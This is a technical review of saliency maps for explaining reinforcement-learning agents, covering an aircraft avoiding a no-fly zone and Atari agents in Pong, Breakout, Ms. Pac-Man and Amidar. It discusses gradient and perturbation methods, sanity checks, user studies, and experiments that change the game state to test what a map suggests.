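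Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) state in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to all of a classifier's outputs can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing any decision. A Q-network's outputs are more constrained because they have to predict actual returns. The part shared by all actions is therefore meaningful, but it describes how good the situation is and doesn't affect the choice between turning left and right.

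In chess, this can mislead people. Puri and colleagues describe a position in which removing the white queen lowers the value of all of White's moves about equally. Older saliency maps highlight the queen, although it has no part in the winning move. The researchers gave 15 puzzles to 40 experienced players. Players solved 57 per cent without a map, 41 and 25 per cent with maps from two older methods, and 72 per cent with maps from the researchers' own, which concentrates on the chosen move.

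For the aircraft, the part of the Q-value that all actions share is probably much larger than the differences between actions. The flight covers roughly 40 nautical miles in 315 steps, or about 0.13 nautical miles per step. A single wrong 5° turn, corrected at the next step, moves the aircraft only about 20 metres off course. The exit reward falls by 10 points per nautical mile, so this turn lowers it by about a tenth of a point, compared with up to 200 points for reaching the target. A map of the highest Q-value will therefore mostly show which inputs affect the reward for reaching the target.

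The danger may hardly appear in the highest Q-value. A Q-value estimates the return if the agent chooses the best action at every later step, and an aircraft that does this will avoid the zone if it still can. At 5° per step, its tightest turn has a radius of about 1.5 nautical miles. Even when flying straight at the centre of the zone, it could turn away until it was about 1.3 nautical miles from the edge. Before that point, an accurate estimate for the best action includes none of the 200-point penalty. The zone lowers the value only slightly, because flying around it adds about ten steps.

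The penalty would instead show up in the Q-values of actions that make a collision unavoidable, and the published map leaves those out. If its zone scores measure concern for safety, that concern must come from errors in the network's estimates or from the small loss of reward caused by the detour.

### A reward that comes closer

Discounting can make the distance to the target look more important towards the end of the flight. With a discount factor of γ, an aircraft n steps before the one that earns the 200 points has a value of 200γⁿ if it incurs no penalties on the way. If it were one step further back, its value would be lower by 200γⁿ(1 − γ), which grows as n falls.

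| Steps to go | Value with γ = 0.99 | Effect of one step with γ = 0.99 | Effect of one step with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9.8 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 150 | 44.3 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 73.2 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 180.9 | 1.81 | 0.20 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, one step of progress matters about 18 times as much near the end as near the beginning. An accurate network estimate has to reproduce this increase, even though the target, the reward and the agent's aim stay the same throughout. With a factor of 0.999, a step matters only about a third more near the end. Readers can't tell how much of the rise in the distance's curve this effect explains without knowing which discount factor was used. How the increase divides between the distance and the y-coordinate again depends partly on chance.

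Discounting makes near rewards count for more than remote ones, and it does the same for penalties. A hazard and a goal that are equally far away therefore keep the same relative weight at any distance. Discounting could be called a kind of changing priority, but it is very different from an agent that first concentrates on safety and then turns to its goal.

### A share that grows because others shrink

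If the authors scaled the scores at each step to add up to 100 per cent, as in one version of the robot's map, the scaling could have put a peak in a flat curve. A raw score of 2 for the zone is 50 per cent of the total when the other inputs' scores add up to 2, but 80 per cent when they add up to 0.5.

Changing an input's units can have a similar effect. If the heading's gradient is 0.01 per degree and the other inputs' gradients total 2, the heading's share is 0.5 per cent. In radians, the same gradient is about 0.57 and the share is 22 per cent. The other inputs' shares all shrink, and they shrink most at the steps where the heading's gradient is largest, so the peaks in their curves can move.

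Discounting and scaling together can produce a result very like the published one. If the zone's raw score is 1 throughout the flight and the distance's score follows the column for γ = 0.99 in the table above, the zone has 91 per cent of the total with 300 steps to go. Its share falls to 69 per cent with 150 steps to go, 58 per cent with 100 and 36 per cent with 10, while the distance's share rises from 9 to 64 per cent. Someone who saw only these shares could easily conclude that the agent had shifted its attention from safety to its goal. The example doesn't produce the zone's peak in the middle of the flight, which would need another cause, such as the switching of hidden units.

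### Tests that would separate the explanations

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), gradient scores describe causes only under assumptions about how the data arise, which researchers rarely state and which seldom hold. For the aircraft, researchers could replace those assumptions with a few experiments, since the network is small enough to retrain many times.

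The researchers could add a meaningless seventh input with a constant value of 20. Its weights would receive the same updates as the zone's, whether the training rule was plain gradient descent or Adam. If its curve also peaked between steps 150 and 200, the zone's peak would not be evidence of concern for safety. The researchers should also plot the raw gradients next to the normalised ones to show which peaks come from scaling. Finally, they could retrain the agent with a discount factor of 0.999, which should remove most of the rise in the distance's curve if discounting caused it.

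The zone's coordinates can become informative only if the zone moves during training. The researchers could place it at random in each episode and train the agent until it can fly around it wherever it is. They should also remove the distance from the inputs, or at least combine its gradient with those of x and y. If Mehmeti and colleagues are right, the three phases should reappear, and their timing should depend on the zone's position. For instance, the zone's peak should come later if the zone is further down the grid.

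Moving the zone at a chosen step would test the agent's behaviour directly. Atrey and colleagues used similar changes to test claims about Atari agents. The original network was never trained on a moving zone, so the aircraft might fly straight through the new position or make a detour around the old one. Either result would show that its path didn't depend on the zone's coordinates in the way the map suggests.

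Using an agent trained on moving zones, the researchers could place a second zone directly ahead of the aircraft just after it passed the first, when the published map shows the goal becoming more important than the zone. If the agent turned away as promptly as it did the first time, it would almost certainly still be giving weight to safety, and the zone's curve should rise again. If the curve stayed low while the aircraft avoided the second zone, it would be a poor measure of what the agent was responding to.

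A map meant to explain the choice of action should show the gradient of a difference between Q-values. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) studies networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers, and at each step takes the gradient of the margin between the chosen action and the best alternative. For Q₁ = 10 + d and Q₂ = 9 + d, this gives d a score of zero, as it should. For the aircraft, the difference between the Q-values for turning left and turning right might be easier to follow than this margin, because the best and second-best actions may change places often. Using a difference wouldn't by itself solve the problem of the constant inputs, since their random weights can affect the difference too.

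Passing a simple test of faithfulness also would not settle which map to believe. Afifi compared plain gradients with two other attribution methods by altering the customer or depot that each map ranked most important and checking whether the decision changed. The three methods did about equally well but emphasised different kinds of input. In one type of network, the plain gradient gave about 60 per cent of the importance to vehicle capacity and demand, whereas integrated gradients ranked time windows first.

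Finally, the researchers should repeat everything with different random starting weights. Afifi trained four copies of each routing network and found that any two copies agreed on the most important location only about half the time. They agreed more often on the most important group of inputs, in 63 to 99 per cent of comparisons, depending on the network. Broad groups may therefore be safer to interpret than single inputs. For the aircraft, the obvious groups would be its own position, its heading and the zone, but a "goal" group would overlap with the position group.

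Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found even less stability when they trained 20 small neural networks on medical data with 30 features, many of them closely correlated. For 87 per cent of feature pairs, the order of importance was unstable across the networks. They prove that no ranking of correlated, equally useful features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete all at once. But correlation alone doesn't cause the problem. In a set of loan records, three pairs of correlated features kept the same order every time because one feature in each pair was clearly more useful. The aircraft's distance and y-coordinate are almost interchangeable near the exit, so they are more likely to resemble the medical data.

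Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of many models and reporting ties where the order is uncertain. For the aircraft, averaging the signed gradients would remove much of the random difference between the zone's two coordinates. It wouldn't remove the part that both weights share with the bias, so an average over a thousand networks could still show a smooth, repeatable peak for a zone that never moved.

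## Atari agents: blurring parts of the screen, and what viewers learned from the result

An Atari agent receives thousands of pixels instead of six named inputs, and a single pixel means little by itself, so in 2018 Greydanus and colleagues scored small patches of the screen. They made videos in which every frame has two maps, one for the agent's policy and one for its value estimate. According to Saulières, most experiments with saliency maps for reinforcement learning have used Atari games, so most of the evidence on whether people can rely on such maps comes from these games.

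### Blurring one patch at a time

At each step, the network in these agents receives an 80 by 80 pixel grey image, and it has an internal memory for earlier frames. Its actor gives a probability for each action, and its critic estimates V.

Greydanus and colleagues wanted to remove information from part of the image without adding any. A grey square covers a patch, but it also adds edges and a colour to which the network may react. They used a blur instead. For a patch centred on a given pixel, the altered frame is

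I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Here, I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is about 1 at the centre of the patch and fades towards 0 around it. The formula applies to each pixel separately. Suppose a pixel of the ball has a brightness of 0.9 in the original and 0.3 in the blurred copy. At the centre of the patch, its brightness would drop to 0.3. Five pixels from the centre, where M is about 0.6, it would drop to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54. The ball becomes a smudge, so the network's input no longer shows exactly where it is.

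The researchers then run the network on both versions of the frame and compute two scores for the patch:

policy score = ½ × the sum over all actions of (change in logit)²

value score = ½ × (change in V)²

Logits are the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities using softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total for all actions. Greydanus and colleagues repeat the procedure for every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 patches per frame, and overlay the policy scores in blue and the value scores in red.

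The formulas limit what the colours can show. Squaring removes the sign, so a bright patch may have made an action more or less attractive. The two scores also have different units, so bright red beside faint blue doesn't show that a region matters more to the critic than to the actor. And a change in logits need not change the policy. For example, if an agent has two actions with logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73 and 27 per cent. A blur that raises both logits by 3 leaves these probabilities unchanged but scores 9, while one that swaps the logits reverses the agent's preference but scores only 1. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they produced sharper maps than probabilities.

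Blurring also can't measure the importance of empty space. The middle of a plain black area looks the same after blurring, so its score is zero even if the agent relies on that area being empty.

### What the videos seemed to show

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. After watching ordinary video, Greydanus and colleagues thought the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But the saliency video highlighted little except the agent's own paddle as the ball approached, and only the ball after the winning shot. They concluded instead that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent is completely predictable.

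The network's memory could also explain the ball's low score. The method blurs only the current frame, so the memory still contains information from earlier ones. An agent that depended heavily on the ball could estimate its position from memory and hardly react to the blur. Blurring the ball in several successive frames would help distinguish the two explanations.

In Space Invaders, the actor's map marked a new target while the critic's still marked an alien that the agent had just destroyed. The critic's map moved to the new target later, as the shot and its reward came closer, so the apparent time of the switch depends on which map is used. The actor's map is the better guide to the choice of action, and the critic's shows where the network predicts reward. This distinction matters for Breakout, where the critic's map lit up at one end of the brick wall. Greydanus and colleagues took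 this as the start of a plan to dig a tunnel, a claim that Atrey and colleagues later tested by changing the game.

Maps of weaker agents led to a finding that was easier to verify. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors and ignore the ghosts. This prompted the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that the agent received zero for being caught, so it had no direct penalty to learn from.

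The researchers also built a test with a known answer. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen, which showed an expert agent's most likely action, and trained new agents to copy the expert. A control group of agents trained with random values in the same pixels. Both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. In all three games tested, the saliency maps clearly showed which agents used the hints.

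This is good evidence that the method can find a shortcut, but the case was easy because the hints were in one isolated place and revealed the answer at every step. The test doesn't show that the maps can distinguish a plan from a reflex, or a concern for safety from an interest in reward.

### Scoring only the chosen action

Puri and colleagues designed their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), to remove two kinds of misleading highlight. Some features, like the white queen in their chess example, change the value of every action equally. Others mainly change the value of actions the agent didn't choose.

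SARFA begins by applying softmax to the Q-values, which gives each action a share. The drop in the chosen action's share when a feature is hidden, Δp, measures what the authors call specificity. If all Q-values fall by the same amount, the shares don't change and Δp is zero. SARFA then leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, and measures how much hiding the feature changes them. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The rest of the calculation is

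K = 1 / (1 + D)

score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either is low. The following table applies three methods to an invented agent that has Q-values of 3, 1 and 0 and chooses the first action. The middle column uses the score from *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018), which is the fall in the chosen action's Q-value.

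| Effect of hiding a feature | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Q-values fall by 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the chosen action's Q-value falls, by 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Only the last action's Q-value rises, by 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.45 |

Greydanus and colleagues' method scores the change that has no effect on the choice highest. SARFA scores that change zero and ranks the change to the chosen action highest. SARFA's discount for effects on other actions is milder than the description suggests, since the score in the last row would be 0.55 without it.

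Whether that discount is desirable depends on the question being asked. A hazard often affects behaviour by making another action worse, as the pit does when it is to the robot's right. The Q-values are then 8.1 for moving ahead, 6.6 for left and −10 for right. If hiding the pit raised the value of moving right to 6.6, SARFA would give the pit a score of 0.12, compared with 0.22 without the discount, even though the pit is the whole reason for not turning right. A SARFA map could therefore understate how much hazards affect an agent's choices.

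SARFA's scores also depend on the size of the rewards. In the invented example, lowering the best Q-value from 3 to 2.2 reduces its share from 84 to 71 per cent. If all the rewards were ten times as large, the same policy would have Q-values of 30, 10 and 0. Lowering the best Q-value to 22 would leave its share at almost exactly 100 per cent, so the feature's score would be nearly zero. For the same reason, every feature's curve can drop at steps where one action is far better than the rest.

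The evidence that SARFA helps people comes from chess puzzles, where its maps raised players' accuracy and cut their average time from 78 to 67 seconds. Puri and colleagues describe the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no maps, but the results in their paper contradict this. Players who saw the Iyer maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players without maps, and took 102 seconds on average. Puri and colleagues also asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in each of 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps agreed with them best. Both tests used maps of moves by Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, so a good map was a hint to the solution. The tests show that SARFA finds pieces that matter in chess, but not how a particular network chose its move.

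### Randomising what the network learned

A map can look sensible because it outlines the objects in the picture, whatever the agent has learned about them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and making the map again. The paper randomises the weights either in a single layer or in successive layers until the whole network is random. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. The plain gradient of a function such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do.

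Researchers also compare a network trained on correctly labelled images with one trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, two popular ways of producing cleaner gradient maps, among the methods whose maps turned out not to depend on the network or its training data.

However, the result can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, as the plain gradient did, because its maps for trained networks marked the relevant object and differed from its maps for random networks. A method may therefore fail the test because the only prominent object in each image is also the one that determines the label.

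A map can pass the test and still be incorrect. The gradient map of the aircraft would pass easily, because its scores for the no-fly zone depend on the network's weights, but those scores would still not show what happens when the zone moves.

Huber, Limmer and André (2022) applied the test to five methods in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*: Greydanus's, Puri's, occlusion sensitivity, RISE and LIME. Occlusion sensitivity slides a small black square across the screen, RISE averages the results of many random masks, and LIME hides combinations of larger image segments and fits a linear model to the changes in output. They trained deep Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, and made maps for 1,000 frames of each game. They then randomised the networks' layers cumulatively, starting with the output layer, and compared the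 new maps with the originals on pixel ranking, visual structure and edge direction.

Occlusion sensitivity, RISE and SARFA passed. LIME passed on ranking and structure, but the edges in its maps stayed similar. In their preprint of the benchmark, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) attribute this to LIME's image segments, whose outlines don't depend on what the network has learned.

Greydanus and colleagues' method did badly at the first stage because its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. That layer converts the network's internal signals into action values, so a map that hardly depends on it can reveal little about the choice between actions. A likely explanation is that the score, which sums squared changes over all actions, mostly reflects how strongly a blur disturbs the layer before the output. A large disturbance there usually produces large changes in the output,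 whether the final weights are trained or random.

Huber and colleagues tested two possible remedies. Replacing the blur with black made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the output layer. This result supports the criticism by Puri and colleagues and weakens any conclusion about the agents' choices that rests on the original policy maps. However, the benchmark used networks that estimate Q-values, while the original agents had separate actor and critic outputs, so the size of the problem may differ.

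### Uncovering the marked pixels

A second test measures whether high-scoring pixels affect the output. Many researchers remove these pixels and see how far the output falls. Huber and colleagues thought this too similar to the way perturbation maps work, so they did the reverse. They started with a fully covered frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the image, highest-scoring first. If the map is right, the output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve.

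They covered the frames with either black or random noise. They measured both the Q-value of the chosen action, which mostly reflects how good the situation is, and its advantage over the average action, which is closer to the reason for choosing it. The table gives the results for the advantage, with maps of random numbers as a baseline.

| Game and cover | Greydanus and colleagues | SARFA with black patches | SARFA with blur | Random map |
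|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, black | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, noise | −0.03 | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.22 |
| Breakout, black | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Breakout, noise | −1.52 | −0.92 | −0.40 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite, black | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Frostbite, noise | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders, black | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Space Invaders, noise | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.89 |

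SARFA maps made with black patches easily beat the random maps when the test also covered parts of the screen in black, but scored below them in all four games when the test used noise. Maps made with blur beat the random maps in every game when the test used noise, but lost much of their lead when it used black. The results varied widely from frame to frame, especially in Breakout. Even so, the pattern suggests that a map shows an agent's sensitivity to one kind of damage, and that a test can favour maps made with similar damage. The comparison was also generous to all the methods, because the researchers chose each method's settings by its performance on this test.

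No method did well on every measure. SARFA was best for the advantage, and occlusion sensitivity was generally better for the Q-value. With a black cover, occlusion sensitivity scored 3.08 in Ms. Pac-Man and 5.65 in Frostbite, against about 0.5 for random maps. The game's score display shows why the two measures differ. In the preprint, Huber and colleagues note that the other methods regularly marked the display, which helps to predict value, while none of the SARFA maps they inspected did. Temporal maps of value and choice could therefore have different peaks even if both were accurate.

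Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, used a harder test. They kept only the marked parts of the image and checked whether the agent still chose the same action. With maps from Greydanus and SARFA, it did so in only 17 per cent of frames from Super Mario Bros and 42 to 46 per cent from Ms. Pac-Man, but in 93 and 98 per cent from a simple driving simulator. Their own method, VisionMask, scored between 88 and nearly 100 per cent in all six environments. High scores are expected because they train a second network to produce masks that preserve the agent's choice. RISE reached 93 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man with maps that spread importance almost evenly over the screen, so a map can score highly without singling out any part of the image.

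### What viewers learned

Even an accurate map is useful only if people understand it. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which used the hint pixels, and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 11 students (35.5 per cent) chose the agent that didn't rely on hints. After watching the same videos with maps, 18 (58.1 per cent) did. About two-thirds also identified the hints as the other agent's main source of information. No group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. But many students said they changed their answer because of the highlighted dots, so the maps are the most likely cause. The maps highlighted the flaw directly in this case, so students didn't have to infer an agent's plan from them.

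Predicting an agent's actions is more difficult. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) studied 124 people with no background in AI. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of several objects at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted each attack, then saw what the agent did, along with saliency maps, bars showing how much of each type of reward it expected, both, or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

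People who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply that this difference accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in the two groups' scores. In comparisons across all participants, the reward bars account for about 5 per cent (p = 0.012) and the maps for 2.4 per cent (p = 0.086), which could be due to chance. The maps may have helped people notice changes over time. Of the 15 people who mentioned that the agent behaved differently when it was close to destruction, 10 had seen maps. About half of all participants saw maps, so chance alone would give seven or eight.

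The better descriptions didn't generally lead to better predictions. Accuracy depended on the situation and didn't improve with practice. At two decision points, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did no better than guessing. At three others, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Some of those with both had tried to consider everything in the displays, while people without explanations could reason more simply, for example that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. Iyer and colleagues had also asked people to predict Ms. Pac-Man's next move using maps. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) reviewed both studies in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* and found no clear advantage for maps in predicting actions.

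They suspected that maps might work better if people saw them at the right moments. They summarized each agent's strategy in a few short clips, and compared clips from random moments with clips from important and varied ones. They counted a moment as important if the best action had a much higher Q-value than the second best. Half of the 133 participants saw clips with saliency maps in green. The clips showed three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one trained on the normal score, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose which of two agents should play for them.

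| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Important clips | Important clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices between agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Average score for naming important objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |

None of the improvements from adding maps was statistically significant. The largest, from 54 to 65 per cent, had an effect size (rank correlation) of 0.21, where 0 means no difference between groups and 1 means no overlap. Choosing better clips had a clearer effect. For naming objects, the correlation was 0.34 without maps and 0.58 with them. Adding maps to random clips halved the score for naming objects, but the researchers tested only for improvement, so they didn't establish whether the maps caused the drop.

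Adding maps to the important clips raised the average score for written descriptions from 1.50 to 2.13 (rank correlation 0.195, p = 0.088), mainly because people noticed that the agents concentrated on the area around Ms. Pac-Man. The maps helped show where an agent looks, but the important clips did more to reveal its goals.

An agent whose highlights were spread over the screen hadn't yet learned what was important, but some viewers in pilot studies thought it was good because it seemed to consider more information. The maps may have contributed to this mistake. They came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network, and a randomisation check showed that they depended too little on the last layers to distinguish between actions.

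The maps didn't noticeably change people's confidence in that study. Asking people what they think of an explanation doesn't show whether they have learned anything from it. Zuo and colleagues showed 63 people nine frames with VisionMask maps and asked whether the maps helped them understand the agent. More than 89 per cent of the answers were positive, but nobody tested the participants' understanding. Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026) evaluated other kinds of explanation in *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!* and found that people rated their usefulness differently for predicting an agent's behaviour and for understanding it. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, gave people explanations while they worked with an agent in real time and found no significant improvement in performance.

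*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing priority claims. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. In each question, participants saw an explanation of one agent's decision and chose its goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation.

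| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

People who saw the saliency maps did no better than chance at identifying an agent's goal. Nearly half of their answers were confident or very confident, and only about a quarter of those were right. The errors also followed a pattern. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. For example, 37 of 100 answers about the agent whose goal was to lose a life gave its goal as eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks disagree about which features are important for a goal. An agent whose goal is to avoid a ghost and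 one whose goal is to be caught both need information about the ghost's position.

Each question used a map of a single frame, so a sequence of maps might have helped more. But a sequence would also have shown the agent's movements, and the most successful explanation in the study was a video of the agent playing, without a saliency map.

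## Breakout, Amidar and Pong: changing the game to test what a map suggests

Researchers also draw conclusions from saliency maps, and they rarely test those conclusions. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map for game-playing agents, and found 46 claims in 11 of the papers that used a map as evidence about an agent. In all 46, the researchers took a bright region to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did. They reported further experiments for only three of the 46 claims.

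All three of those claims described a weakness in an agent. One was that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. When the researchers put an extra pellet beside the route, the agent went past without eating it. A Space Invaders agent seemed fixed on shooting from the left, and it kept doing so after the researchers turned the aliens' formation upside down, although the tactic no longer worked. A Seaquest agent seemed not to have learned that its submarine has to surface for air, and further games showed that it died mainly of suffocation.

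Nobody tested the flattering claims in the same way, and several of them concern safety. One is that an agent crossing a road in Freeway correctly ignores distant cars and concentrates on the more dangerous ones nearby. Another is that a Ms. Pac-Man agent scans the paths ahead and takes a different one when it sees a ghost. These claims have the same form as the one about the aircraft and the no-fly zone. Others are too vague to test, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

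### Changing the game instead of the picture

In the template that Atrey and colleagues recommend, the claim about the aircraft would be that the zone's coordinates are salient, so the network has learned how close the zone is, which results in a path that keeps clear of it. The map is evidence only for the first of these three parts, and each part can be false while the others are true. For example, the aircraft might keep clear of the zone because it has memorised a path.

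To test the other two, Atrey and colleagues change the game's state, meaning the stored positions, scores and other values that the program uses to draw each picture. Making a perturbation map changes only the picture. Blurring an enemy leaves a smudge, whereas changing its stored position makes the game draw the enemy normally in a new place.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion alters pixels without changing the game's state. A semantics-preserving change alters the state but keeps the concept in question, as when a wall of bricks moves sideways with its gap intact. A "fat-hand" change, such as their example of moving the player to a new position, also alters the concept or something else that matters, so the result is hard to interpret.

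These experiments need a game whose state researchers can edit. The original Atari source code isn't available, so Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) wrote *ToyBox*, a set of close copies of the games that researchers can pause, edit and restart.

Even a properly drawn picture may be unfamiliar to the agent. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) divide a game's states into those the agent meets when it follows its own policy, those it could meet under another policy, and valid states that no policy can reach. They tested a trained agent in Amidar, a maze game in which the player earns points by walking along every line segment while avoiding five enemies. Before the game started, they filled in one segment, which no player could do, leaving slightly less of the level to complete. The agent's reward fell to about a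 tenth of what it had been.

An agent can therefore fail after a change because the state is new to it, regardless of how it behaved in familiar states. Such a failure refutes a claim about a general ability, such as "the agent aims at tunnels", but it is weaker evidence about what the agent was doing in the original episode.

### Moving the bricks in Breakout

For their own tests, Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and Amidar with A2C, an actor-critic method, for 40 million steps. They made gradient maps, perturbation maps, and object maps, which are produced by masking one whole object at a time. They measured an object's saliency as the average score in a box around it.

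The first test was of the best-known claim about Breakout, that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around above it and clears many bricks. In the template, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and therefore aims the ball there. If so, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. The researchers moved the whole wall sideways by different distances, and the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right of the screen, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern didn't return. The saliency depended on the tunnel's position as well as on its being a tunnel.

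This test measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. Foley and colleagues had already tested the behaviour, using agents trained with a different method, PPO. They removed all but one brick from a column, so that a single hit would complete a tunnel, and repeated this for every brick in the wall. An agent that looks for tunnels should finish any of them quickly, but the median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps depending on the brick, because the agents sent the ball to the same places whatever the layout. An agent trained for 10 million steps favoured the right side, and one trained for 50 million favoured the centre column.

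Foley and colleagues call the tunnelling claim completely unsupported because their agents were good at making only one particular tunnel. The two papers used different agents, so the behaviour of one group can't explain the maps of the other. Still, both results suggest that the agents had learned about a place on the screen and that people watching them interpreted this as a strategy.

### Changing the score in Amidar

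In Amidar, the score display was often as salient as the player's own figure. One possible reason is that the game always unfolds in the same way, so the agent can use the score to track how far along its route it is. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, ran each version 50 times, and recorded the reward and the display's saliency over the first 1,000 steps. The table gives the correlation between the changes in reward and object-map saliency from the normal game.

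| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Replaced by a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed at one number between 0 and 200 | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 |

The changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the display's saliency followed nearly the same course as before. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation. The saliency curve alone is a poor guide to whether the agent is playing well or about to die.

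The paper describes the correlations as statistically insignificant in all but one case, although its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The relationship is therefore weak but probably not zero. Part of it may come from how the researchers handled early deaths. When an agent died early, they set the saliency to zero for the remaining steps and held the reward at its last value, which would make the two fall together.

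The score display was salient, and changing it changed how well the agent played, so the map correctly identified the display as an input that mattered. The results also fit the idea that the agent used the score to track its progress through the game, although strange numbers could disrupt a network that didn't use the score that way. But the map couldn't show how much the agent's behaviour would change, or in which direction.

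### Moving the enemies in Amidar

The third test matters most for the aircraft. When Atrey and colleagues watched the maps, enemies close to the player seemed more salient than distant ones. They put the natural interpretation in their template: enemies are salient, so the agent has learned to identify the ones close to it, which results in its avoiding collisions.

They first checked whether the impression was correct, which needs only a recording. Over 1,000 frames of one episode, they measured each enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, horizontal plus vertical. They then changed the game, moving salient enemies closer to the player or further away at each step, and measured saliency again. In the table, a negative correlation means that closer enemies were more salient, and each range covers the five enemies.

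| Kind of map | Ordinary play | After moving the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.28 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Perturbation | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Gradient | −0.15 to −0.06 | 0 for every enemy |

(For one enemy, the paper prints an object-map correlation of −0.298 in ordinary play. This is almost certainly a misprint for −0.0298, the value that fits the p-value beside it, and the table treats it as such.)

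Atrey and colleagues conclude that there was no substantial correlation even in ordinary play. That is fair for the object maps, where the sign of the correlation differs from one enemy to another. It is less clear for the perturbation maps, where all five correlations are negative with tiny p-values, so closer enemies did tend to be slightly more salient. Distance accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation, but that may have been enough to create the impression.

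The relationship mostly vanished when the researchers moved the enemies. It remained for one enemy in the perturbation maps (r = −0.13, p = 0.01), but one such result in ten tests across the object and perturbation maps could easily be chance. Judging from the p-values, the perturbation test had only about 100 to 400 frames per enemy, so it might have missed a weak effect, but not a strong one. So enemies may have been more salient when close because of something else that tended to happen at the same time, such as the player reaching a certain part of the maze.

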